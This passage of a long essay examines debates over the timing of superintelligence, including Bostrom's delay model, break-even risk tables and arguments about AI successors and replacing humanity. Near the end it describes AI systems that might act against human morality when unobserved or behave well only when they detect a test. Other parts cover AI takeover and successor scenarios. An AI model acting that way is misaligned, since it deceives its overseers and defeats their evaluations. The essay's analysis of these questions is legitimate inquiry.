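In a more elaborate version, Bostrom separates the time needed to develop human-level AI from a pause before its full release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In one scenario, developers would normally need five years, during which the risk falls by 5% a year. Once they have the system, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and then 25% a year for another year. Starting from a 50% risk, the best plan, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth",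 is to skip the five years if possible and then pause for about sixteen months.

Accelerationists would like the first half of that advice and safety advocates the second. But the advice works only if developers can study a finished system before launch without it doing serious damage. In the model, catastrophe can happen only at launch, whereas Yudkowsky expects a system that clever to be dangerous as soon as it exists. If he is right, developers would need to start being careful before they finish building it.

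The best launch date also varies from person to person. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people with miserable lives have less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. A healthy 20-year-old can wait much longer. Bostrom adds that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should probably launch sooner than his main results imply.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states that its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Its two versions also differ in how strongly they claim that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, which is one of the paper's main claims. The PDF says this "becomes clear", while the LessWrong version calls it only "plausible". The weaker word is better because the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

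### How readers received it

The paper spread quickly. Marginal Revolution, a popular economics blog, posted its abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) described it as a mathematical case for "cautious acceleration" and a striking change in his thinking. The paper shocked Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his views about AI. Bostrom has changed his emphasis, but in 2003 he had already described the conflict between speed and safety for living people.

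Some readers on LessWrong were grateful. One wrote that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress, and that the community treats this point as taboo. The reader added that those billions include LessWrong's own members and their parents.

Most of the criticism was about whose interests Bostrom counts. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, compared Bostrom's assumption to the outlook of someone who wants to live and doesn't care how many others die for it. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled the whole future on faint hopes of immortality. Jan Kulveit, a researcher, objected that living people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end.

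Bostrom replied that he thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible position, not the whole truth about ethics, and that he wanted to find out what it implies. He added that governments already come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. He had argued in the paper that concern for children, who benefit from waiting, roughly balances concern for elderly parents, who don't. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but nothing balances the wish that humanity should continue, which counts only in favour of caution.

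How much people care about future generations is partly an empirical question. Habryka pointed to climate policy and to rules for storing nuclear waste over centuries as evidence that they do. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were simply asked about human extinction did not rate it as uniquely bad.

One reader tested how much the wish would need to matter by supposing, in Bostrom's basic model, that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, a selfish person waits eight months and can expect about 1,120 more years. Someone willing to make the sacrifice waits eleven years and can still expect about 1,008. The longer wait reduces the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%. In the other cases in Bostrom's basic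 table, the wait also grew by at least four years. His advice to hurry therefore depends on people giving almost no weight to anyone who comes after them.

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never discusses consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes the gamble. He expects that ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of extinction they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown his reckless conclusions, by saying that they only follow from an assumption he doesn't fully hold.

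The demand for consent is easy to sympathise with, but it doesn't settle whether to launch or wait as clearly as Häggström suggests. People who will die before a halt ends might have voted to risk launching, though a halt, unlike extinction, is reversible.

Readers also asked why Bostrom had given so little attention to other ways of staying alive. He accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would change his results. If people became confident that one was coming, he writes, it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence, because most of them would still be alive by then. But he never estimates how likely such a treatment is. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to enhance human researchers might also lead to one.

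Cryonics, which many Extropians signed up for, raises the same issue. One commenter observed that Bostrom's reasoning is at least as good an argument for freezing the dead, which puts nobody else at risk. If everyone who died during a halt were frozen and had a 20% chance of revival, the expected number of lives lost to the halt would fall by a fifth. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would justify a longer wait, and said there was a fair chance that present methods already preserve people well enough. He doubted that many people would use them, since hardly anyone has so far. Low uptake is a good reason for a government to leave cryonics out of its calculations, but a poor one for a transhumanist who has already signed up.

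### The break-even point

A rougher calculation shows what the two sides need to believe. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose that a successful launch would save everyone then living and a failed one would kill them all. A person alive today then reaches the long life only by surviving both the wait and the launch. If launching now carries a 10% risk of extinction, that person's chance is 90% without a delay. After a year's delay, it is 99.25% multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. The two chances are equal if the year reduces the risk to about 9.3%, a cut of roughly 0.7 percentage points.

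The table extends the calculation to longer delays, assuming deaths continue at today's rate. It shows how low the risk must fall for people now alive to be no worse off.

| Risk if launched now | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 10% | 9.3% | 2.7% | Impossible |
| 50% | 49.6% | 45.9% | 35.5% |
| 95% | 94.96% | 94.6% | 93.5% |

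If the risk that AI kills everyone is 10%, a thirty-year halt looks terrible for people now alive. More than a fifth of them would die during it, and even a perfect solution to the alignment problem could not make up for those deaths. At Yudkowsky's level of pessimism, the same halt benefits them if it lowers the risk from 95% to just under 93.5%. Most of those who died waiting would have died in the launch anyway, so they lose very little by the delay. Yudkowsky can therefore defend his halt solely by its benefit to people now alive, without appealing to the trillions who might live later.

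On the impersonal view, a far smaller cut in risk would justify delay. If cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, a one-year delay requires a cut of only a ten-millionth of a point. That is about seven million times less than the 0.7 points needed to justify it for people now alive. A thirty-year halt would require a cut of three millionths of a point.

These figures depend on some large simplifications. The most important are these:

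- Everyone gets the cure. If only the rich did, most people would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit, and the case for hurrying would be weaker.
- The cure adds centuries. If it added only 20 years, a death during the wait would cost someone those 20 years, while extinction would cost the average person about 60. The break-even cut for a year would fall to around a quarter of a point.
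- There are no outcomes worse than death. One LessWrong commenter thought it quite likely that a few powerful people would control a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else permanently.
- Nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime.

The last of these matters most on the impersonal view. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching superintelligence against other dangers that accumulate while people wait, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to accept. For example, suppose that engineered plagues and nuclear war together carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and that a superintelligence would end that risk. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it reduces the AI risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points, even for someone who cares only about the far future. That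 is a seventh of the person-affecting figure instead of a seven-millionth. Binder also thought that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole.

Bostrom's model makes waiting look more harmful than the table does. He chose a death rate of 2.5% a year because it gives an average of 40 remaining years. But if 2.5% of people died each year, that would be 200 million deaths, more than three times the number he cites at the start of his paper. In reality, deaths are concentrated among the old, and most people with 40 years left will almost certainly be alive next year.

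The difference has a large effect on short delays. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of eight months. At the real death rate of 0.75%, it gives about eleven years. That is somewhat of an overestimate, because people now alive would age during the wait and die at a faster rate. But the best delay in this case is still years rather than months, even for someone who cares only about people now living.

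### How much safety a delay buys

All of these calculations need an estimate of how quickly waiting makes the launch safer, which depends partly on the kind of delay. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move to secret programmes or less careful countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI training stops, capability could jump suddenly when the pause ends, leaving no time to adjust. A temporary halt could also become permanent. Bostrom adds that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation may have good personal reasons to put off the launch again.

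He is most comfortable with a leading company using its head start to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when competitors catch up. An international prohibition could last much longer and would leave no country where the work could continue, which makes it more effective but also more likely to become permanent.

One critic on LessWrong replied that most of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail, and that a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. This is true by definition, but a government has to choose before it knows whether the pause will succeed. If a treaty has an even chance of cutting the risk by four percentage points and an even chance of raising it by three, the expected gain is only half a point. That is ample on the impersonal view, but for people now alive it isn't enough to justify even a one-year delay at a 10% risk.

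In this example the disagreement is purely ethical, and it arises only when a year's delay reduces the risk by less than about 0.7 percentage points. The delay is justified on both views if the reduction is larger, and on neither if the risk stays the same or rises. A small reduction is likely if the initial risk is already low. At a 5% risk, a year of research that removes a tenth of the risk gains half a point. Someone who mainly wants to save the living should then launch, while someone who counts future generations equally should wait.

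The two views also differ about when to stop waiting. At a 50% risk, both support a first year of delay if research is going reasonably well. A person-affecting transhumanist will at some point want to launch while the danger is still considerable, because parents and friends are dying. On the impersonal view, people should keep waiting until further research achieves almost nothing or other dangers become more pressing. Habryka's and Häggström's objections concern this disagreement, and better forecasts of AI risk would not resolve them.

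More and Yudkowsky have a different kind of disagreement, because both want living people to escape death. The table shows that this wish can support either policy, depending on the size of the risk. More is right that a halt does harm that transhumanists in particular should feel, since many of the early ones hoped to be saved themselves. But supporting a halt betrays that hope only if the halt lowers people's chances of reaching a longer life, and at the risk Yudkowsky expects, even a modest improvement in safety would raise them. Deciding which of them is right requires knowing how much a year of research reduces the danger. Bostrom didn't know either, so he tried rates from zero to 99% a year.

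## Which successors would count as the posthuman future

Bostrom's calculations about delay count only people. If a launch kills everyone, the machines that remain add nothing to the total, however clever or happy they are. Some accelerationists would include them, because they think a civilisation of AI systems could be a good future even with no humans in it. If such a civilisation replaced humanity, Yudkowsky might therefore say that the posthuman future had been lost, while a supporter of e/acc would say that it had arrived.

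### Three kinds of successor

People who hope for a posthuman future have meant different things by it. Some mean personal transformation, in which people now alive choose to become posthuman, for example by stopping their ageing, improving their memory or uploading their minds. Others mean merging, in which people and AI systems become so closely connected that they think as a single mind. Still others mean replacement, in which AI systems take over and carry on intelligence without humans.

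The roboticist Hans Moravec discussed all of these in *Mind Children*, published in 1988, the same year as the first issue of *Extropy*. He mainly forecast that robots would replace humanity. He expected robots as intelligent as people within about fifty years, and thought they would then design their own successors. He called the robots children because they would inherit human culture, though not human genes. They would eventually go their own way, and humanity would fade out like an elderly parent.

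Moravec also wanted individual humans to be able to join their successors. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans the brain of a conscious patient one thin layer at a time and writes a program to imitate each layer. The patient presses a button to switch between the living tissue and the program. When he can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient is running on a computer.

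The transhumanists of the 1990s took up both ideas. Moravec gave a paper on robots at the Extropy Institute's first conference in 1994, and Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that he was ready for humanity to die giving birth to something greater, which is close to Moravec's forecast. The people who signed up for cryonics wanted personal transformation, as did More. Merging also has a precedent in Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity, which treated computers that amplify human intelligence as a separate route to superhuman minds.

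Each camp can therefore point to an earlier thinker who supports its view. But Moravec was cheerful about machines replacing humans because he assumed they would inherit something of value from humanity, which safety advocates doubt.

### Whether evolution would weed out zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences, so nothing hurts it and nothing pleases it. The founders of e/acc tell their readers not to worry about creating machines of this kind. Their argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* has three steps:

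1. Consciousness appears once an intelligent system is large enough and has enough layers, much as water freezes once it is cold enough.
2. More intelligent systems are better at finding resources, so over time they become more common.
3. Zombies are at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" against conscious minds, so the conscious minds will win.

The first and last steps of the argument are in tension. If every sufficiently large intelligence becomes conscious, there will be no highly intelligent zombies for the conscious minds to defeat, and competition is irrelevant. If highly intelligent zombies are possible, intelligence doesn't guarantee consciousness, and the founders need to explain what advantage consciousness gives. It gives none over zombies in the strict philosophical sense, because a zombie does exactly what its conscious twin does and natural selection acts only on behavior.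 The argument therefore works only if experience lets a mind do something that an unconscious mind couldn't do as efficiently.

Evolution kept consciousness in humans, and presumably in many other animals, which suggests that it was useful or at least came with something useful. But evolution had to work with neurons and could only modify what already existed. Engineers have more freedom and may be able to build intelligent successors without consciousness, just as people eventually flew better with fixed wings and engines than by flapping like birds.

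Energy use is a poor guide to consciousness. A kettle uses about a hundred times as much power as a human brain and, as far as anyone can tell, isn't conscious. The ability to find fuel is a poor guide too, though the founders could cite it to exclude kettles. Plants capture the sunlight that nearly all other life depends on, and they make up roughly four fifths of the living matter on Earth, measured by carbon, yet few people think that wheat is conscious. Animals haven't displaced plants in hundreds of millions of years, and they would starve without them.

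So neither energy capture nor evolutionary success implies consciousness. The founders have to limit their claim to competition between equally intelligent minds, some conscious and some not, and nobody has observed such a competition.

At best, the founders' argument shows that conscious minds would win, but those minds might be miserable. Pain survives in animals because it keeps them from injuring themselves. A market in AI workers could similarly reward those that felt constant anxiety about falling behind.

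The advice not to worry about zombies also implies that the founders think a victory for the zombies would be bad. But they ask people to follow the "will of the universe" as well. If unconscious machines turned out to spread fastest, following that will would mean helping them spread, while anyone who valued consciousness would try to stop them. The notes don't address this case because the founders assume that what spreads and what is valuable will always coincide. An accelerationist who would resist the zombies is already judging what the universe favours by some other standard of what is good.

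### "Value is Fragile"

Yudkowsky had answered a very similar argument thirteen years before the founders wrote their notes. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claims that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals with a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morality shape it. His reason is that human values have many parts, and that losing a single one can sometimes spoil everything else. He gives the examples of three imaginary minds:

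- One has almost every human value but never gets bored. It finds the best possible experience and repeats it until the end of time.
- One wants the right feelings but doesn't care what they are about. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and has done neither.
- One cares about everything except experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this mind is possible.)

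Yudkowsky then considers the reply that boredom must be useful, since it evolved, and that any mind without it would fail to thrive. This is the zombie argument with boredom in place of consciousness. He answers that the useful part is exploration, which a mind can benefit from without ever being bored. An efficient maximiser that moved to a new town for a year and wanted only the best dinners might try a dozen restaurants, then eat at its favourite every night without tiring of it. On average, it would eat better than a person who got tired of the favourite and kept looking.

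Yudkowsky says he would be happy for humanity's successors to be a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. He argues that a taste for strangeness and variety is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't have. He therefore doesn't expect a wonderful alien civilisation to appear by accident if nothing that wants one is left to create it.

The essay states a conclusion more than it proves one. Yudkowsky says a proper defense would require about three quarters of everything he had posted on the blog where it appeared. He also imagines minds that control the whole future and pursue their goals to the limit, whereas several AI systems that had to bargain with one another might leave more variety. People's values also differ, so if every small difference ruined the future, entrusting it to another human would be nearly as dangerous as entrusting it to a machine.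 Yudkowsky allows that some losses would not be fatal, so he needs a way to tell which ones would be.

The essay also predates the current practice of training AI on human data. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that even AI systems with different preferences from ours will probably be conscious, and will largely share human social and moral concepts because of this training. Barnett is happy to give such AIs a place in the legal system and some control of the future, as he would with human children. His argument adds a mechanism to Moravec's picture, since the training data would pass on the inheritance.

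Barnett's argument is a good reason to doubt that a modern AI system would lack a value such as boredom, since it has read about boredom many thousands of times. It is a weaker reason to expect the system to care about that value. A successful swindler, for example, understands trust but doesn't honor it. Barnett claims only that the machines would share our concepts, while *Value is Fragile* is about what a mind wants.

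Barnett's view has made him unpopular with some of his old allies. He complains on the Effective Altruism Forum that a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" after he co-founded an AI startup. Thiel made the same accusation against Yudkowsky, with the sides reversed.

### Larry Page and the charge of speciesism

Many accelerationists think it is parochial to worry about whether the future will share human values. The best-known version of this complaint comes from Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, where Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. Musk agreed that he was pro-human.

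Musk told the story on Fox News in April 2023, after he and Page had fallen out, so he is not a neutral witness. But he probably didn't invent it, because the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue about AI at a party, gives a similar account in *Life 3.0* (2017). *Like Elon Musk, I'm a speciesist and proud of it* (2023), an opinion column in spiked, congratulated Musk for embracing the word "speciesist".

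In philosophy, "speciesism" means giving a being's interests less weight simply because of its species. The charge applies to anyone who would deny rights to a conscious AI system because it runs on silicon. It doesn't apply to someone who just doesn't want to be killed, or to Yudkowsky, who fears that the machines may have no experiences, or endlessly repetitive ones.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander found that he could side with either Page and e/acc or Musk and the effective altruists, depending on which future he imagined. He had previously thought that an unbridgeable difference in values separated the two camps. In one future, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art that humans couldn't follow and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the other, a single unconscious machine turns the galaxy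 into paperclips and erases all record of humanity because the records contain useful atoms.

Alexander would want the successors to be conscious, to be separate individuals, and to have art and curiosity. He is not sure they would be conscious, since human consciousness seems to go with brain waves and existing AI systems have nothing like them. Millions of copies of one language model might be more like a hive than a nation. Any machine that pursues a goal will study some physics, because physics is useful for making things, but music looks more like a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and ruthless optimisation could remove it.

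Alexander still has doubts about successors who pass all these tests. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious, more advanced than people, and have hopes and dreams. If humans found a clever way to defeat them, Alexander bets that even Page would want to use it. He adds that it would be very odd to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. Alexander concludes that the rights to life, liberty and property come before any comparison of the two species, and that he would be most willing to accept an AI that replaced people without force.

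This emphasises how the succession happens as well as who succeeds. It leaves room for a peaceful handover, but Alexander's example would disappoint most Extropians. In his optimistic story, humans may die out because they find robots more fun than real relationships. That assumes ageing hasn't been cured, since people who didn't age wouldn't die out merely because they had stopped having children.

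He favours caution because he thinks the AI systems he would be comfortable with will not appear by default. Making a successor that people could be proud of would take the same kind of work as making one they could trust with humanity's fate. On this view, someone who sincerely welcomes replacement has nearly as much reason to care about alignment as someone who dreads it.

### Buterin's plan to merge

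Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, wants fast progress but doesn't want people to be replaced. He set out d/acc in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Differential means speeding up some technologies more than others, and Buterin would favour those that protect people without giving more power to a central authority.

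His later essay has an example set in 2042, in which a dangerous new virus appears and people download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognise it. Air filters in buildings already slow its spread. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, describes the problems he sees in accepting only part of the programme. Decentralised acceleration without the emphasis on defence is roughly e/acc, and offers no good way to respond if humans as a whole lose power to AI. Defence under central control is dangerous because the central authority can be the source of the risk. Defence without acceleration gives up enormous benefits and rewards whoever cheats.

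In 2023 Buterin looked for a future with superintelligence that he would want to live in. He considered Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which immensely capable AIs called Minds look after a contented human population, but objected that the Minds are completely in charge. He also didn't think that people could simply give the orders. He compared the machine to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and who could probably talk the child into signing a release. He concluded that it would be very hard for humans to avoid becoming pets.

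The physicist Michael Nielsen found this plausible but too quick. His *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) points out that computers have become vastly better than people at chess, a very competitive game, yet show no sign of taking over the world championship. The example is less reassuring than it seems, since chess programs aren't built to seek titles. Nielsen expects "a plurality of posthumanities", in which case personal transformation, merging and new AI minds could all happen side by side.

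Buterin's solution is for people to merge with AI in stages. Developers would build AI tools now instead of highly independent agents. Brain-computer interfaces and similar devices would then shorten the loop between a person's thought and the machine's response. Eventually, the superintelligence would be a tightly coupled combination of machines and people. He describes the goal as "mecha suits for the human mind", after the giant robots in Japanese comics that add to a pilot's strength but remain under the pilot's control.

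Yudkowsky thinks that AI will arrive long before anything like this is possible. In a 2008 paper, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", he compared upgrading a brain to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747. The bird has to fly as fast as the aeroplane, survive every intermediate stage and not suffer on the way. Building a 747 from scratch is hard, but easier. His objection is about timing rather than the goal, since he and Soares would like enhanced humans to exist before anyone builds a superintelligence.

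Alexander adds that the merged mind would lose to its competitors. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine playing alone, but now the grandmaster contributes nothing. Astral Codex Ten also notes that people have never merged with their swords or laptops, and that merging with an AI would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be the same person's.

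Buterin makes part of this objection himself. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, he says that under any competition, civilisations in which humans accept a secondary role would outperform those in which they insist on control. A half-human mind has the same disadvantage as long as its human half is slower. So his plan works only if something holds back AI systems with no human half.

By 2025 Buterin had partly accepted this. The criticism he found most compelling was that human-level AI might be three years away, and superintelligence another three, which leaves no time to build all the good things first. He would begin with legal liability for users, which should push developers towards tools that do what their users intend. If convinced that liability was not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. One way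 is to make industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies all sign a permission every week. The signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies could not authorise some chips and not others.

Buterin says a year of emergency effort can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That may be true of computer security, but brain implants need surgery on volunteers and years of monitoring for side effects, so a two-year pause wouldn't produce merged minds. He would need either a much longer pause, which is close to Yudkowsky's policy, or a reason to think independent AI systems wouldn't arrive first.

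Buterin has kept human agency at the centre of his argument. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a summary of his 2026 debate with Verdon, presents d/acc as a way to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that offer safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

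### Who openly welcomes replacement

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has defended replacement more openly than almost anyone else of his standing. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital intelligence or to augmented humans was inevitable. He gave four reasons: nobody governs the whole world, researchers will work out how intelligence operates, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He encouraged people to take pride in the transition, as parents might in their children.

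Sutton's premises are all about what will happen, so they can't show that it would be good. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, starts instead with what would make a successor good. He uses "worthy successor" to mean a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. A machine that was merely powerful would not qualify.

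Critics call people with this tendency "cheerful apocalyptics." Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, an October 2025 post, quotes an essay about industry figures who are untroubled by the prospect of AI pushing humanity aside. According to the essay, they believe that digital consciousness is worth as much as biological consciousness, a view Yudkowsky shares. They also dislike the slow and fragile human body, the essay claims, and accept a version of the maxim that might makes right. Alexander argues against that maxim in his story about the aliens.

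Other evidence is thinner. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) includes a second-hand anecdote, with nobody named, about young AI scientists at a lunch in Palo Alto. They said they would never have a "bio baby", because parents become committed to their human child when commitment to the AI of the future mattered more. If the story is accurate, these scientists went further than the e/acc founders, whose stated aims include population growth.

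Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, a hostile newsletter, puts Page, Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel in one group. The four don't belong together:

- Page's view is known mainly from other people's accounts of what he said at parties.
- Musk has called humanity a "bootloader" for digital superintelligence, meaning the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. That is a prediction, and the man who made it had told Page that he was pro-human.
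- Altman used the same image in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", as the fate that people could avoid by merging with machines.
- Thiel hesitated for a long time in June 2025 when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the human race should survive. He then said yes, and described the transhumanist ideal as turning a natural body into an immortal one, which is personal transformation.

Among accelerationists in the narrower sense, the founders of e/acc come closest to accepting replacement. Astral Codex Ten quotes a Business Insider report, which in turn quotes an e/acc website: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." In their notes, the founders also give up any allegiance to biology and call it counter-productive to stay anchored to the human form. An upload isn't biological but keeps the structure of a human mind, so the website's statement implies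 that e/acc has no special interest in uploads either.

Verdon is milder in conversation and expects augmented people to live alongside AI systems. Andreessen writes about "our" descendants, and Buterin calls for human agency. The founding texts of e/acc permit the replacement of humans, but the best-known accelerationists mostly predict or promise something else. In the surveys that Mowshowitz mentioned, only a small minority of e/acc supporters accepted human extinction.

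### What evidence would bear on the dispute

Integrated information theory, one of the main scientific theories of consciousness, would disappoint both camps if it is right. It implies that an ordinary digital computer has almost no experience, whatever program it runs. AI successors running on such computers would therefore have almost no experience, and the same would be true of Yudkowsky's hundred paranoid uploads. Only longer lives and better biological brains would remain of the posthuman future, unless engineers built very different machines.

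Other theories make consciousness depend on how a system processes information, for example on whether it broadcasts the same information to all its parts at once. On these theories, researchers could look for the relevant features in AI systems. For the zombie argument, it would be most useful to learn whether those features appear on their own when developers train only for performance. If they did so repeatedly in very different designs, the founders of e/acc would have the evidence that their notes lack. Yudkowsky's unconscious optimiser would look much more likely if developers could remove the features without making the system less capable.

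Asking AI systems whether they are conscious is less informative. Language models are trained on text by people who write constantly about their inner lives, so a model would produce claims of an inner life whether it had one or not. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have suggested keeping an AI system away from everything people have written about consciousness, then seeing whether it comes up with the idea by itself. This would be difficult with systems trained on most of the internet.

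Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about values and so expect different behaviour from AI systems. If Barnett is right, systems trained on human writing should keep treating others decently as they become more capable, even when nobody is watching and they could gain by doing otherwise. Yudkowsky's view implies that some of them will explain human morality perfectly but act against it when that benefits them. Good behaviour in a test proves little if the system can detect that it is being tested, so researchers would also need to examine its internal workings. Even a pattern that holds for today's systems might not hold for one much cleverer than the people studying it.

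Evidence of this kind could bring Verdon and Yudkowsky closer together, since both say they want a future full of conscious minds. It would matter less to an Extropian who signed up for cryonics to see the future himself, because a future full of happy machines would still not include him.
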